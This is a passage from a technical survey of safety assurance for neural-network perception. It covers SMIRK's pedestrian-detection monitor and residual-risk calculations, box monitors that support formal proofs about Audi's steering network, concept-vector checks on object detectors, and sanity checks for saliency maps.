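The effect on the road would depend on speed. At closing speeds above 12.5 metres a second, or 45 km/h, the radar's warning can come while the pedestrian is still more than 50 metres away, a range at which the monitor caused no pedestrians to be missed. The risk is greater at lower speeds, or when someone steps into the car's path late.

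### Braking in the simulator

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. It chose them from 2,430 and 324 possible combinations of starting position, distance, speed and other conditions, aiming to cover every pair of conditions at least once. For example, at least one scenario should have a child and a fast car, and at least one should have a fast car and a pedestrian who starts on the right, but no scenario has to have all three. The team then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

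SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in all 25 pedestrian scenarios it began braking at the first possible image. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres a second before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres, and the speed barely fell from 16 metres a second. Both count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to begin braking.

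The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs counting repetitions, and SMIRK braked every time. Eight runs are too few to contradict the image results. If the monitor rejected him in 9% of encounters, there would still be a 47% chance (0.91⁸) that it accepted him in all eight.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator bears little resemblance to a real road. Hardly anything except the clouds varies between scenarios, and only scripted objects appear. The detector's negative training examples were empty roads and cylinders. All the shapes share one simplified radar signature, and the team notes that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. They expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles better than the evidence about data and deployment will.

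### Calculating the residual risk

A safety case needs to state how often a wrong output gets past the monitor. The calculation is simple:

rate of accepted errors = error rate × probability that the monitor accepts an error.

For SMIRK, the detector's error rate is 330/158,066, or 0.21%. The monitor accepted 23 of the 330 errors, or 7%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.015%, the figure in the results table.

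The second factor has to be measured on the network's errors. The monitor accepted 98% of all detections, right and wrong. Using this figure would assume that acceptance is independent of whether the detection is correct, and would give a residual rate of 0.2%, which is far too high here. The same mistake can also make the estimate too low, which is dangerous. Suppose a monitor accepts 5% of the outliers in a benchmark, and a network is wrong on 0.2% of its inputs. Multiplying the two gives a residual rate of 0.01%. But if the network's errors are on familiar-looking images, of which the monitor accepts 95%, the true rate is 0.19%, or 19 times as high.

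Even when a monitor is tested on errors, the result applies only to similar errors. SMIRK's 7% combines two kinds of error. The monitor accepted none of the 306 shapes and 23 of the 24 misplaced boxes. If the false detections on some other road came from statues and posters of people, the monitor might accept nearly all of them, and the residual error rate would be close to the detector's own.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar difficulty in systems with a backup channel, which fail only if both channels fail. A hard input is likely to make both fail, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two channels' failure rates to get the system's failure rate. The same reasoning applies to a detector and its monitor, particularly when both learned from the same images.

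An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard. The detector errs on 0.1% of the easy inputs and 10% of the hard ones, and the monitor accepts 1% of errors on easy inputs and 50% of errors on hard ones. Within each group, the two are independent. The detector's overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

Weighting the monitor's acceptance rates by the same shares of inputs gives 5.9%, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.064%. The correct calculation treats the groups separately:

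0.9 × 0.1% × 1% + 0.1 × 10% × 50% = 0.50%.

This is almost eight times as high, because nearly all the errors occur on the hard inputs, where the monitor is weakest.

The first factor also depends on the test set. Zhao and colleagues define the failure probability by weighting each input by how likely it is to occur in operation. In SMIRK's verification data, shapes made up about 3.7% of the images within 80 metres, and the detector mistook about 5% of them for pedestrians. Had shapes made up 1.5% of the images, the detector alone would have met the limit of 0.1% with the same 5% error rate on them. Nobody knows the right share for a real country road, where the objects would also differ from these shapes.

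The 306 rejected images also amount to fewer than 306 independent tests, because they come from at most 40 simulated crossings, 20 for each shape, and successive images of one crossing are nearly identical. By the rule of three, 306 independent tests without a failure would limit the share of accepted shapes to about 1%. With 40 independent tests, the limit would be about 7%. There are only two examples of a third kind of object.

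Zhao and colleagues propose combining test results with other evidence, such as formal proofs or records of how developers built a network. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer states only a limited prior belief, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that belief. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a system fails on at most one input in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% belongs to a system that always fails, so the expected failure rate could be as high as 10%. A run of 1,000 independent tests without a failure rules out a system that always fails, and the worst-case expected failure rate drops to about 1.4 in 10,000. With an initial confidence of 50%, it would be 3.8 in 10,000. The engineer still needs grounds for the initial confidence, and the method assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, which Zhao and colleagues call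 a major challenge.

### The argument in the safety case

The team built its safety case with AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning that the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a diagram of its part of the argument. SMIRK's safety case includes 34 documents and other items, even though the system covers only one kind of road in good weather.

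The monitor supports this argument in two places. In the requirements stage, one claim is that the component rejects inputs unlike its training data, and the evidence given in the diagram is the monitor. The existence of a monitor does not show that it works, so the claim depends on test results from a later stage. The corresponding claim about missed pedestrians is more detailed, with separate claims about performance and robustness. In the deployment stage, the monitor is the reason given for why foreseeable errors will not lead to a hazard. A new kind of object that the monitor accepts would weaken both parts of the argument.

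The case of the construction worker also exposes a gap in the argument about data. The data must include every type of pedestrian who may appear on the road. The full data set meets this requirement, but the autoencoder learned from only three of the eight figures. The team used different figures for training and testing because the simulator's images vary so little that a test on familiar figures would have shown little. With only eight figures in total, reserving enough for a good test left too few for training.

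AMLAS starts from safety requirements that developers must obtain elsewhere. To obtain them, the team followed ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard for systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, for example because a neural network processing camera images does not recognise a person in unusual clothes. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. Malfunctions are covered by ISO 26262, which fits learned software poorly, as the first section described.

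The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the system on the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. When they find an unacceptable risk, they change the system or restrict its use, then test again. This cycle led to the 10-metre limit after the monitor failed at short range. The worker would be a reason to repeat the cycle, perhaps by training the autoencoder on more figures or raising the threshold. Either change could let more shapes through, so the team would also have to repeat the tests for ghost braking.

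Neither document settles how good a monitor has to be. According to Henriksson, ISO 21448 lists 103 methods for reducing risk but does not explain how to evaluate a safety measure for a deep network. He wrote the same in 2023 about ISO/PAS 8800, which was then in preparation, and CARIAD's complaint about the published document suggests that the gap remains. Borg and colleagues took their 93% target for correct detections from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could reach it. The developer of a real braking system would instead have to derive the target from the harm that the remaining 7% could cause.

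## A camera-based driving network: a proof that holds while a monitor stays silent

It is easier to decide how good a monitor must be when it checks an assumption of a formal proof, because the proof determines what the monitor must check. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) combines a monitor with a proof for a driving network developed by Audi. The network, a standby for another system, takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should head for and the direction it should face.

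The team wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". As with pedestrians, limits on pixel values cannot express the condition that the road bends strongly to the right, and the whole network is far too large for a verifier.

### Proving only the late part

Cheng and colleagues split the network at one of its last layers. The early part turns the image into a fairly short list of activations, called features, and the late part computes the output from them. The late part is small enough for the kind of solver that handled the ACAS Xu networks, but the solver also needs a description of which feature values can occur.

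If the features could take any real value, most properties would be false. Engineers could instead calculate the range of each feature when every pixel may take any brightness. Those ranges cover every possible image, but Cheng and colleagues report that the solver then always finds counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic, such as images without any texture. The team therefore ran the training images through the early part of the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each feature. These ranges form a box. The solver tries to prove the property for every point in the box, and in operation a monitor checks that the features of each new image lie inside it.

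Suppose the late part computes a steering value 2a − b from two features, and this value must never exceed 1.5. Larger values mean further left. On the training images, a ranges from 0 to 1 and b from 0.5 to 2, and these ranges form the box. The steering value is largest when a is 1 and b is 0.5, which gives 1.5, so the requirement holds throughout the box. A new image with a = 1.4 falls outside the box and raises an alarm. Its output may still be acceptable, since b = 2 would give 0.8, but b = 0.5 would give 2.3, which is over the limit.

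While the monitor is silent, the steering value is at most 1.5 for any image, including random noise or a road in another country. A missed outlier cannot break this guarantee, because its features lie in the box and the proof covers the whole box. This is an advantage over the monitors in the previous sections. Rounding in the early part doesn't break the guarantee either, because the monitor checks the features that the computer actually produced.

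The guarantee covers only the stated property. If the early part of the network mistakes a shadow for a lane marking and the features stay within their usual ranges, the monitor raises no alarm, and the car may steer wrongly by any amount the limit allows.

### A learned stand-in for "the road bends right"

The property applies only to right bends, so the solver needs a definition of a right bend in terms of the features. Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier for this on human-labelled images. It takes the same features as the late part and outputs yes or no. The solver then searches the box for a point where the classifier outputs yes and the steering value is too far left.

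Suppose the classifier in the example outputs yes whenever b is at least 1. In that part of the box 2a − b never exceeds 1, so the solver can prove a tighter limit for right bends than for roads in general. Suppose also that an image of a right bend gives a = 1 and b = 0.6. Both features are within range, so the monitor stays silent, but the classifier outputs no and the steering value is 1.4. The proof is still correct because it covers only images for which the classifier outputs yes, but the car has exceeded the limit of 1 that engineers thought they had proved for all right bends.

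The strict version of the method assumes that the classifier is right about every image, but Cheng and colleagues also give a version for imperfect classifiers. The guarantee still holds if the classifier reports a right bend where there is none, since the solver then only covers more points than necessary. The problem is a right bend that the classifier misses, because the solver may then leave it out. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier outputs no, the property holds with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues also require the network's output to be safe on any right bends in the training data that the classifier misses.

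This figure can look better than it is because γ is a share of all images. If 5% of images show right bends and the classifier misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the property could fail on 20% of right bends. A classifier that always outputs no would leave the solver nothing to check, so the proof would be trivial, yet the guarantee would still be 95%. A safety case should state the share of right bends that the classifier misses. Engineers can bound that share only with labelled test images, so the proof still depends on testing, but only for identifying right bends.

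### What the team could prove about Audi's network

Under these conditions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in a right bend, and they suspect this is due to a limitation of the network itself.

The researchers could not build the classifier for some properties. One trained to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They think this happens because networks tend to discard information in the late layers that the output does not need. If the features contain no information about the neighbouring cars, the suggested path can't depend on those cars, and a proof about the late part of the network can't establish anything useful about them.

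The training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, with some variation in weather and lane. The paper doesn't report γ or how often the monitor would raise an alarm. It shows the method can work on a large network but gives little evidence about how safe this one is.

### Larger boxes and weaker theorems

A box that follows the training data exactly will reject some ordinary images. If the box is built from n images that are exchangeable with the new one, the new image exceeds the largest recorded value of a given feature with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and falls below the smallest with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With d features, the probability of an alarm is therefore at most 2d/(n + 1). This bound is 0.13% for 40 features and 60,000 images, but 17% for 84 features and 1,000 images. Training images are not quite exchangeable with new ones, so the true rate can be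 higher.

The obvious remedy is to widen every range by a small buffer δ, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. In the steering example, the largest value in the widened box is

2(1 + δ) − (0.5 − δ) = 1.5 + 3δ.

If the requirement allowed steering values up to 1.8, the buffer could be at most 0.1. Accepting the image with a = 1.4 would require a buffer of 0.4, and the steering value could then reach 2.7. Even a better solver could not prove the theorem for this larger box, because the theorem is false there.

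An existing safety proof can sometimes cover a slightly larger range of inputs. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example with two inputs, each between 1 and 2, and outputs known to lie between 1 and 8. The network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, is 100. If each input range is widened by 0.01 at both ends, every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, so the output changes by less than 2. The new outputs lie between −1 and 10, so a requirement that they stay between −10 and 10 still holds without a new proof.

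Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, chooses the buffer more carefully. For each training image, he calculates how far the features could move if every pixel, or every activation in some earlier layer, changed by at most Δ, and he makes the box include all of these values. The paper proves that an image within Δ of some training image at that layer can never raise an alarm.

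In a test on a laboratory race track, this lowered the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images a second, that is a drop from about 220 false alarms an hour to 45, which is still a lot for a car that has to react to each one. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever raised any alarm.

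A monitor can also raise fewer alarms by tolerating a few features outside their ranges. The 2023 tutorial describes one that might ignore up to two violations. This may be sensible for detecting outliers, but it invalidates the proof. In the steering example, ignoring a single violation would let through the image with a = 1.4 and a steering value of 2.3.

Engineers can also change the shape of the region. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that simple ranges were often too coarse to prove anything useful, because the box they form includes combinations of feature values that never occur together. They sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring features. If a never exceeds b on the training images, then 2a − b, which equals a + (a − b), is at most 1 instead of 1.5. The monitor must then check this condition too, and it raises an alarm when an input violates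 it.

### Boxes for each class

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling independently developed box monitors in *Outside the Box* (2019) to detect images of unknown classes. They build separate boxes for each class, using only training images that the network labels correctly. Within each class, a clustering algorithm groups images with similar features, and each group gets its own box. The monitor accepts an image if its features lie in any box of the class that the network predicts.

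Several small boxes would also help a proof. Suppose the training images in the steering example form two groups, one with a between 0 and 0.4 and b between 0.5 and 1, the other with a between 0.6 and 1 and b between 1.2 and 2. The steering value is at most 0.3 in a box around the first group and 0.8 in a box around the second, whereas a single box around both groups allows values up to 1.5. With two boxes, the monitor also raises an alarm for an image that falls between the groups.

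Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the others as outliers. With five known and five unknown classes of handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm. For traffic signs, they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so they enlarged the boxes by 10% and used coarser groups. They plot most detection rates as bar charts without giving the numbers.

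They also tried "octagons", which add limits on the sums and differences of every pair of features. Simple boxes on four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The bounding-box score of Yahiaoui and colleagues works in a similar way.

Like any box monitor, this one never rejects an image it was built from. But Henzinger and colleagues point out that an image inside the box may still belong to another class.

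### Stored on/off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only whether each neuron in a late layer is on or off. For each class, they store the patterns of all training images that the network labels correctly. Their monitor rejects a new image if its pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than a chosen number of neurons.

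They tested this on a network for handwritten digits, monitoring 40 neurons, and on the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign network, monitoring a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. Calculating from the percentages they report, the digit network mislabelled 119 of 10,000 images. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images.

| Test images | Neurons allowed to differ | Rejected | Wrongly labelled among the rejected |
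|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 | 82 (11%) |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 (22%) |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 (32%) |
| Stop signs | 0 | 79 | 8 (10%) |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 6 (55%) |

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise the last column, which shows that rejections become more meaningful as the tolerance grows. For the digits, however, the monitor goes from catching 69% of all errors to catching 16%. The stop-sign results look better, since the monitor still catches six of the original eight errors while rejecting far fewer images, but six errors are very little evidence.

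The three argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because any pattern it reports as new really is new. That is true, but it guarantees only that the pattern is missing from the stored list, not that the network made a mistake. Even at the most tolerant setting, the network had correctly labelled about two thirds of the digits that the monitor rejected.

On/off patterns also work poorly for the proof in the steering example. The monitor would accept feature values of both 0.4 and 1.4, since both count as on. Without an upper limit on a, 2a − b has no upper limit either. Ranges are cruder in some ways, but they give the solver the bounds required for the proof.

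### Why not check the output directly?

A car could enforce the rule about right bends without any proof. It would run the classifier on each image and, when the classifier reports a right bend, reject the network's output if it steers far to the left. This check works inside and outside the box but, like the proof, fails on right bends that the classifier misses.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, argue that a proof is still useful when a robot has a shield, a component that replaces unsafe actions during operation. With a shield alone, developers can't predict how often it will have to intervene, or how much worse the robot will then do its job. A proof identifies conditions in which the shield will never be needed.

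Their robots use a version of the split that avoids two weaknesses of the 2020 method. A large model takes in the camera image and the instruction and outputs 12 to 128 numbers, depending on the task. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors and chooses the action. A function forces each of the large model's numbers into the range from −1 to 1, so they can't leave the box and no monitor is needed. Because the sensors measure things like the distance to the nearest obstacle, engineers can write the safety requirement directly, without a learned substitute. The requirement has to hold for every combination of the large model's numbers, so it holds even if that model's output is completely wrong for the scene.

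The drawback is a much larger box, and the property did not hold everywhere in it. In simulation, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the input range, and a shield handled the rest. Robots broke a safety rule in up to 2.7% of runs without the shield and in none with it. In the worst case, the shield lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot completed 18 runs with the shield on and had no collisions, while 27.8% of its runs without the shield ended in one. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of about 15% with the shield on.

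The certificate is statistical. The verifier aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region, by volume, is unsafe. Because a robot does not spend its time evenly across that region, Corsi and colleagues multiply the 0.5% by the certified share and by the highest concentration of the robot's time at any point. If that concentration were 100 times the average, the bound for the robot with 78.9% certified would be 39%, which is too high to be useful in a safety case.

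The approach also requires a sensor that measures what the rule is about. Corsi and colleagues say their method cannot yet express a rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table. Nor can it express "the road bends right" unless a map supplies the shape of the road. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls formal specifications over learned features an open challenge. It proposes building them from distances between feature vectors, for instance to express that a gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. Someone still has to show that a small distance corresponds to the condition in the rule.

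Two other recent papers address what happens when an assumption stops holding. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) gradually weakens the safety guarantee when its model of the perception errors is likely to be wrong in a new environment, whereas the box method would withdraw the guarantee. A box monitor also raises the alarm only after an image has left the box. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead runs a verifier during operation to check a learned safety certificate, a function meant to show that the system stays safe, over all the states the system could reach next. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, this left time for a fallback to take over before the satellite left the certified region.

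## Vision networks checked against human concepts

The classifier that recognised right bends for the proof about Audi's network is a concept detector. Concept detectors also let engineers test a requirement such as "a detected pedestrian has a head and legs" on a network that outputs only boxes labelled "person". Schwalbe's doctoral thesis on automotive vision, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (2022), develops several such tests.

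### From labelled images to a concept vector

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a vector of activations for one region of the image. To find the concept "leg", engineers take images in which people have marked the legs, run them through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate leg positions from all others, leaving the network itself unchanged. For an activation vector x, the classifier computes

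s = w·x + b

and converts s into a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

The weights w form the concept vector. If w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, the activations (2, 1) give s = 1 and a value of 0.73 for "leg". Moving the activations in the direction of w raises this value, and moving them at right angles to w leaves it unchanged. Schwalbe tries several layers for each concept and keeps the best one. In one study she also averages several classifiers to get a more stable vector.

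### Body parts without a person

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, tested the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" on two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Both were trained on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The collection includes the positions of people's eyes and joints, and the team used these to draw circles for eyes, wrists and ankles, and connecting lines for arms and legs. These drawings served as labels for five concept vectors per detector. The team then checked the rule on COCO photographs that it had not used for training.

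The rule applies to each pixel. Let a be the degree to which the pixel belongs to any of the five body parts, and b the degree to which it belongs to a detected person, which is the detector's score for the box around it. Ordinary logic would round both to yes or no. Fuzzy logic keeps the intermediate values, and in one version the rule "if body part, then person" has the truth value

1 − a + ab.

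In this version, values p and q for two body parts combine to p + q − pq, so 0.5 for "leg" and 0.4 for "ankle" give a = 0.7. The alarm value is one minus the truth value, or a(1 − b). A pixel with a "leg" value of 0.73, no other body part detected and a person score of 0.1 gets an alarm value of 0.66. If the "leg" value is 0.45, the fuzzy version still gives an alarm value of 0.41, whereas rounding would turn 0.45 into "no leg" and the rule would hold.

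To score a whole image, the team averaged the alarm values in each window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the size of a typical head, and took the highest average. They counted a pixel as missed if it was inside an annotated person box but the detector did not assign it to a person. They counted an image as faulty if missed pixels filled at least half of some window. This can happen when the detector draws no box or one that is much too small. A missed person too small to fill half a window does not make an image faulty.

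The table gives the results for the version of fuzzy logic above, with calibrated concept values.

| Measure | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with labelled eyes (IoU) | 42.4% | 29.6% |
| Overlap with labelled wrists (IoU) | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Average truth value of the rule | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC for missed pixels | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| AUROC for faulty images | 63.2% | 69.6% |

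(The overlap figures come from the concept vectors before calibration.)

Background pixels help make the average truth values look excellent, because a pixel of sky satisfies the rule just by containing no body part. A detector whose activations contained no trace of legs or eyes would score close to 1. Background pixels probably also explain why the monitor does much better on pixels than on images, since most are easy to recognise as harmless.

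Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors. One of their measures, the F10 score, gives much more weight to recall (the share of faulty images that raise an alarm) than to precision (the share of alarms that are right). With precision P and recall R, it is

101 × P × R / (100 × P + R).

The best F10 score for Mask R-CNN was 0.975 in all six versions of the monitor. A reported 27.7% of the test images were faulty, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have a precision of 0.277 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F10 score of 0.975.

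The 27.7% evidently refers to Mask R-CNN. EfficientDet's best score was 0.993 in every version, and flagging every image would achieve the same score if about 58% of its images were faulty. On this estimate, flagging every image would have a precision of 58%, close to the 60% that the team considers acceptable at a recall of 98%.

The monitor is more useful at a strict threshold. For EfficientDet, it could find a tenth of the faulty images while keeping at least 95% of its alarms correct. That is too few to protect pedestrians, but it gives developers a short list of images to inspect. In the images with the worst scores, the team found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by the edge of the image. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people partly hidden behind something, and seemed to confuse human features with those of animals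 and puppets.

The team also tested the reverse rule, that a detected person should have a body part, to find boxes drawn where there is no person. This rule is close to the requirement about heads and legs. For Mask R-CNN the AUROC was 93%, much higher than for missed people. But only 1.6% of the boxes were wrong, and the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, never exceeded 0.25. So at every threshold, either the monitor missed at least three quarters of the wrong boxes or at least three quarters of its alarms were false.

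Engineers can also extract rules from a network instead of writing them. Schwalbe and her co-authors fed the detected concepts and their positions into a program that searches for logical rules reproducing the network's decisions. They chose training images close to the border between two classes, where the rules have to be most precise. On generated pictures of faces, the rules agreed closely with the network. An engineer can read such rules and notice if one is missing, for instance that the eyes belong above the mouth. However, agreement on the test images does not prove that the network follows the rules internally, because two procedures can give the same answers for different reasons.

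### Captions in place of labelled images

Labelling concepts such as legs and wrists takes work, which must be repeated for each new concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this labelling by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into vectors. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. The team averaged CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a vector for "metallic".

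The tested network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Its activations are not comparable with CLIP's vectors, so the team trained a map from the activations to the vectors. The map is z = Mw + d, where w now stands for the 512 activations before ResNet18's output layer, and M and d are chosen to bring z as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. On test images, the map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

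Mangal and colleagues then wrote properties such as "if the network predicts 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears". A concept's strength is the cosine of the angle between its vector and z. They derived 522 such comparisons from a dataset with labels for 18 attributes. They treated an attribute as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's images. For trucks, pairing each of the six relevant attributes with each of the twelve irrelevant ones gives 72 comparisons.

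Before attempting any proofs, the team checked how often these comparisons held on test images. The comparisons for trucks held consistently, except those involving the attribute "text". The team attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

### What the proof covers

Cosines are not linear, but comparing two of them for the same z is easy. Both contain the length of z as a divisor, so it cancels. Wheels are stronger than ears exactly when

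z·(q₁ − q₂) > 0,

where q₁ and q₂ are the vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. The translation and ResNet18's output layer are linear too, so a solver can search for a violation within seconds. It never has to analyse the rest of ResNet18 or any part of CLIP's image network.

As in the proof about Audi's network, the solver needs a box of possible activations. Suppose there are two activations, w₁ and w₂, and the network predicts "truck" when w₁ exceeds w₂. The strength of "wheels" is w₁, and the strength of "ears" is w₂ + 0.2. If w₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 0.3, the property holds, because w₁ exceeds w₂ by at least 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 added to "ears". If the box extends from 0.4 to 1 for w₁ and from 0 to 0.5 for w₂, it also contains (0.5, 0.4), which the network labels "truck" although "ears" is stronger, at 0.6 against 0.5.

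Mangal and colleagues first built one box around the activations of all training images that ResNet18 assigned to a class, then one around only those it labelled correctly. The second box had smaller violations of the properties. Splitting each class into groups of images with similar activation patterns gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, with even smaller violations. Three of these 21 boxes satisfied every property, but each was a single point, the activations of one image. The team concludes that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

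As with Audi's network, a violation inside a larger box may involve activations that no photograph produces. If the solver finds no violation, the property holds for every image whose activations lie in the box, but only for "wheels" and "ears" as CLIP and the translation measure them. CLIP correctly classified one test image as an aeroplane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship, and so did CLIP's classifier when given ResNet18's translated activations. Mangal and colleagues cite this as evidence that the translation is not exact. It could also mean that the translation worked and that ResNet18's activations resembled those of a ship. When a property is violated, it is similarly unclear whether the network, the translation or CLIP is at fault.

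### Readable and used

The solver checks only that the label and the concept occur together. Mangal and colleagues describe their properties as showing that a network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, but that is a stronger claim, because a concept may be readable from the activations even if the output does not depend on it.

The alarms in the body-part experiment provide some evidence that information can be present at a layer without leading to a detection. In a correct alarm, the concept vector finds a leg or an eye in the detector's activations, but the detector reports no person there. If every readable body part led to a detected person, none of the monitor's alarms could be right. Some alarms may be right by luck, though, given how poorly the concept vectors located wrists.

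An intervention can test whether the output depends on a concept. Engineers change the activations along the concept vector, let the rest of the network run as usual and see whether the output changes. To remove a concept with vector v of length 1 from activations h, they compute

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Suppose a detector's last layer has two activations, one for an upright outline and one for legs, and its score for "person" equals the first. The vector (0, 1) detects legs perfectly. A standing pedestrian has activations (1, 1), and removing the legs component changes them to (1, 0). The score stays at 1, so this detector does not use legs.

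Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, calculated whether a very small step along such a vector would raise or lower the score for a class. In Mangal and colleagues' network, this would take a single multiplication per class, because only a linear layer follows. The 2026 proposal to reject a landing system's output when the features it relies on are absent needs this kind of evidence that the system uses those features, since the absence of an unused feature is no reason to distrust the output.

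Interventions show whether a network uses a concept only if the vector captures the right concept. Suppose a detector uses only an upright outline, but every training image with legs also shows that outline, and every other image shows neither. The activations for legs and outline are then always equal, and a classifier trained from zero weights gives them equal weight, so v is (1, 1)/√2. Removing this vector from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the detector's score drops from 1 to 0. The test would wrongly suggest that the detector uses legs. An intervention can also produce activations that no image would cause.

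The same example shows why a concept vector may shift on new data. If the developers add people standing behind parked cars, with outlines but no visible legs, the classifier has to learn (0, 1) to separate the two groups, and the vector turns by 45 degrees. The evidence for such shifts in real detectors is indirect. Schwalbe's averaging suggests that single vectors can be unstable, but Schwalbe and colleagues trained and tested their vectors on photographs from the same collection, so their results don't show how well a vector for "leg" would work with a different camera or in a country where people wear long coats.

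### Heat maps and random weights

Engineers can also use heat maps to find out what a network uses, by checking whether the highlighted pixels show, say, the pedestrian. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, sets negative values to zero at every ReLU while calculating the gradient, which produces much cleaner pictures.

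Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the heat map after each step. Randomising destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. In maps from two other methods, a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the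 label, changed almost immediately.

In a second test, the team trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so an engineer could have mistaken its map for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly caused these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so even a random network's map may show it and look like the trained network's map, whatever the method. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from the obvious one. In one task, each picture was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Gradients and guided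 backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph when the network was trained, but highlighted both photographs when it was random.

Guided backpropagation passes the test on these tasks, so its failure in 2018 does not show that it ignores the network in general. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the network it explains, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to tell good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is mainly example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises the version of the test that starts randomising at the output.

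The test has nevertheless remained in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to object detectors, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, still cites guided backpropagation as a method that does not depend on a network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to heat maps from HiT, a new image network. The maps changed considerably when the weights were randomised, and the paper infers that the highlighted regions are what the network sees. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map could depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong pixels.

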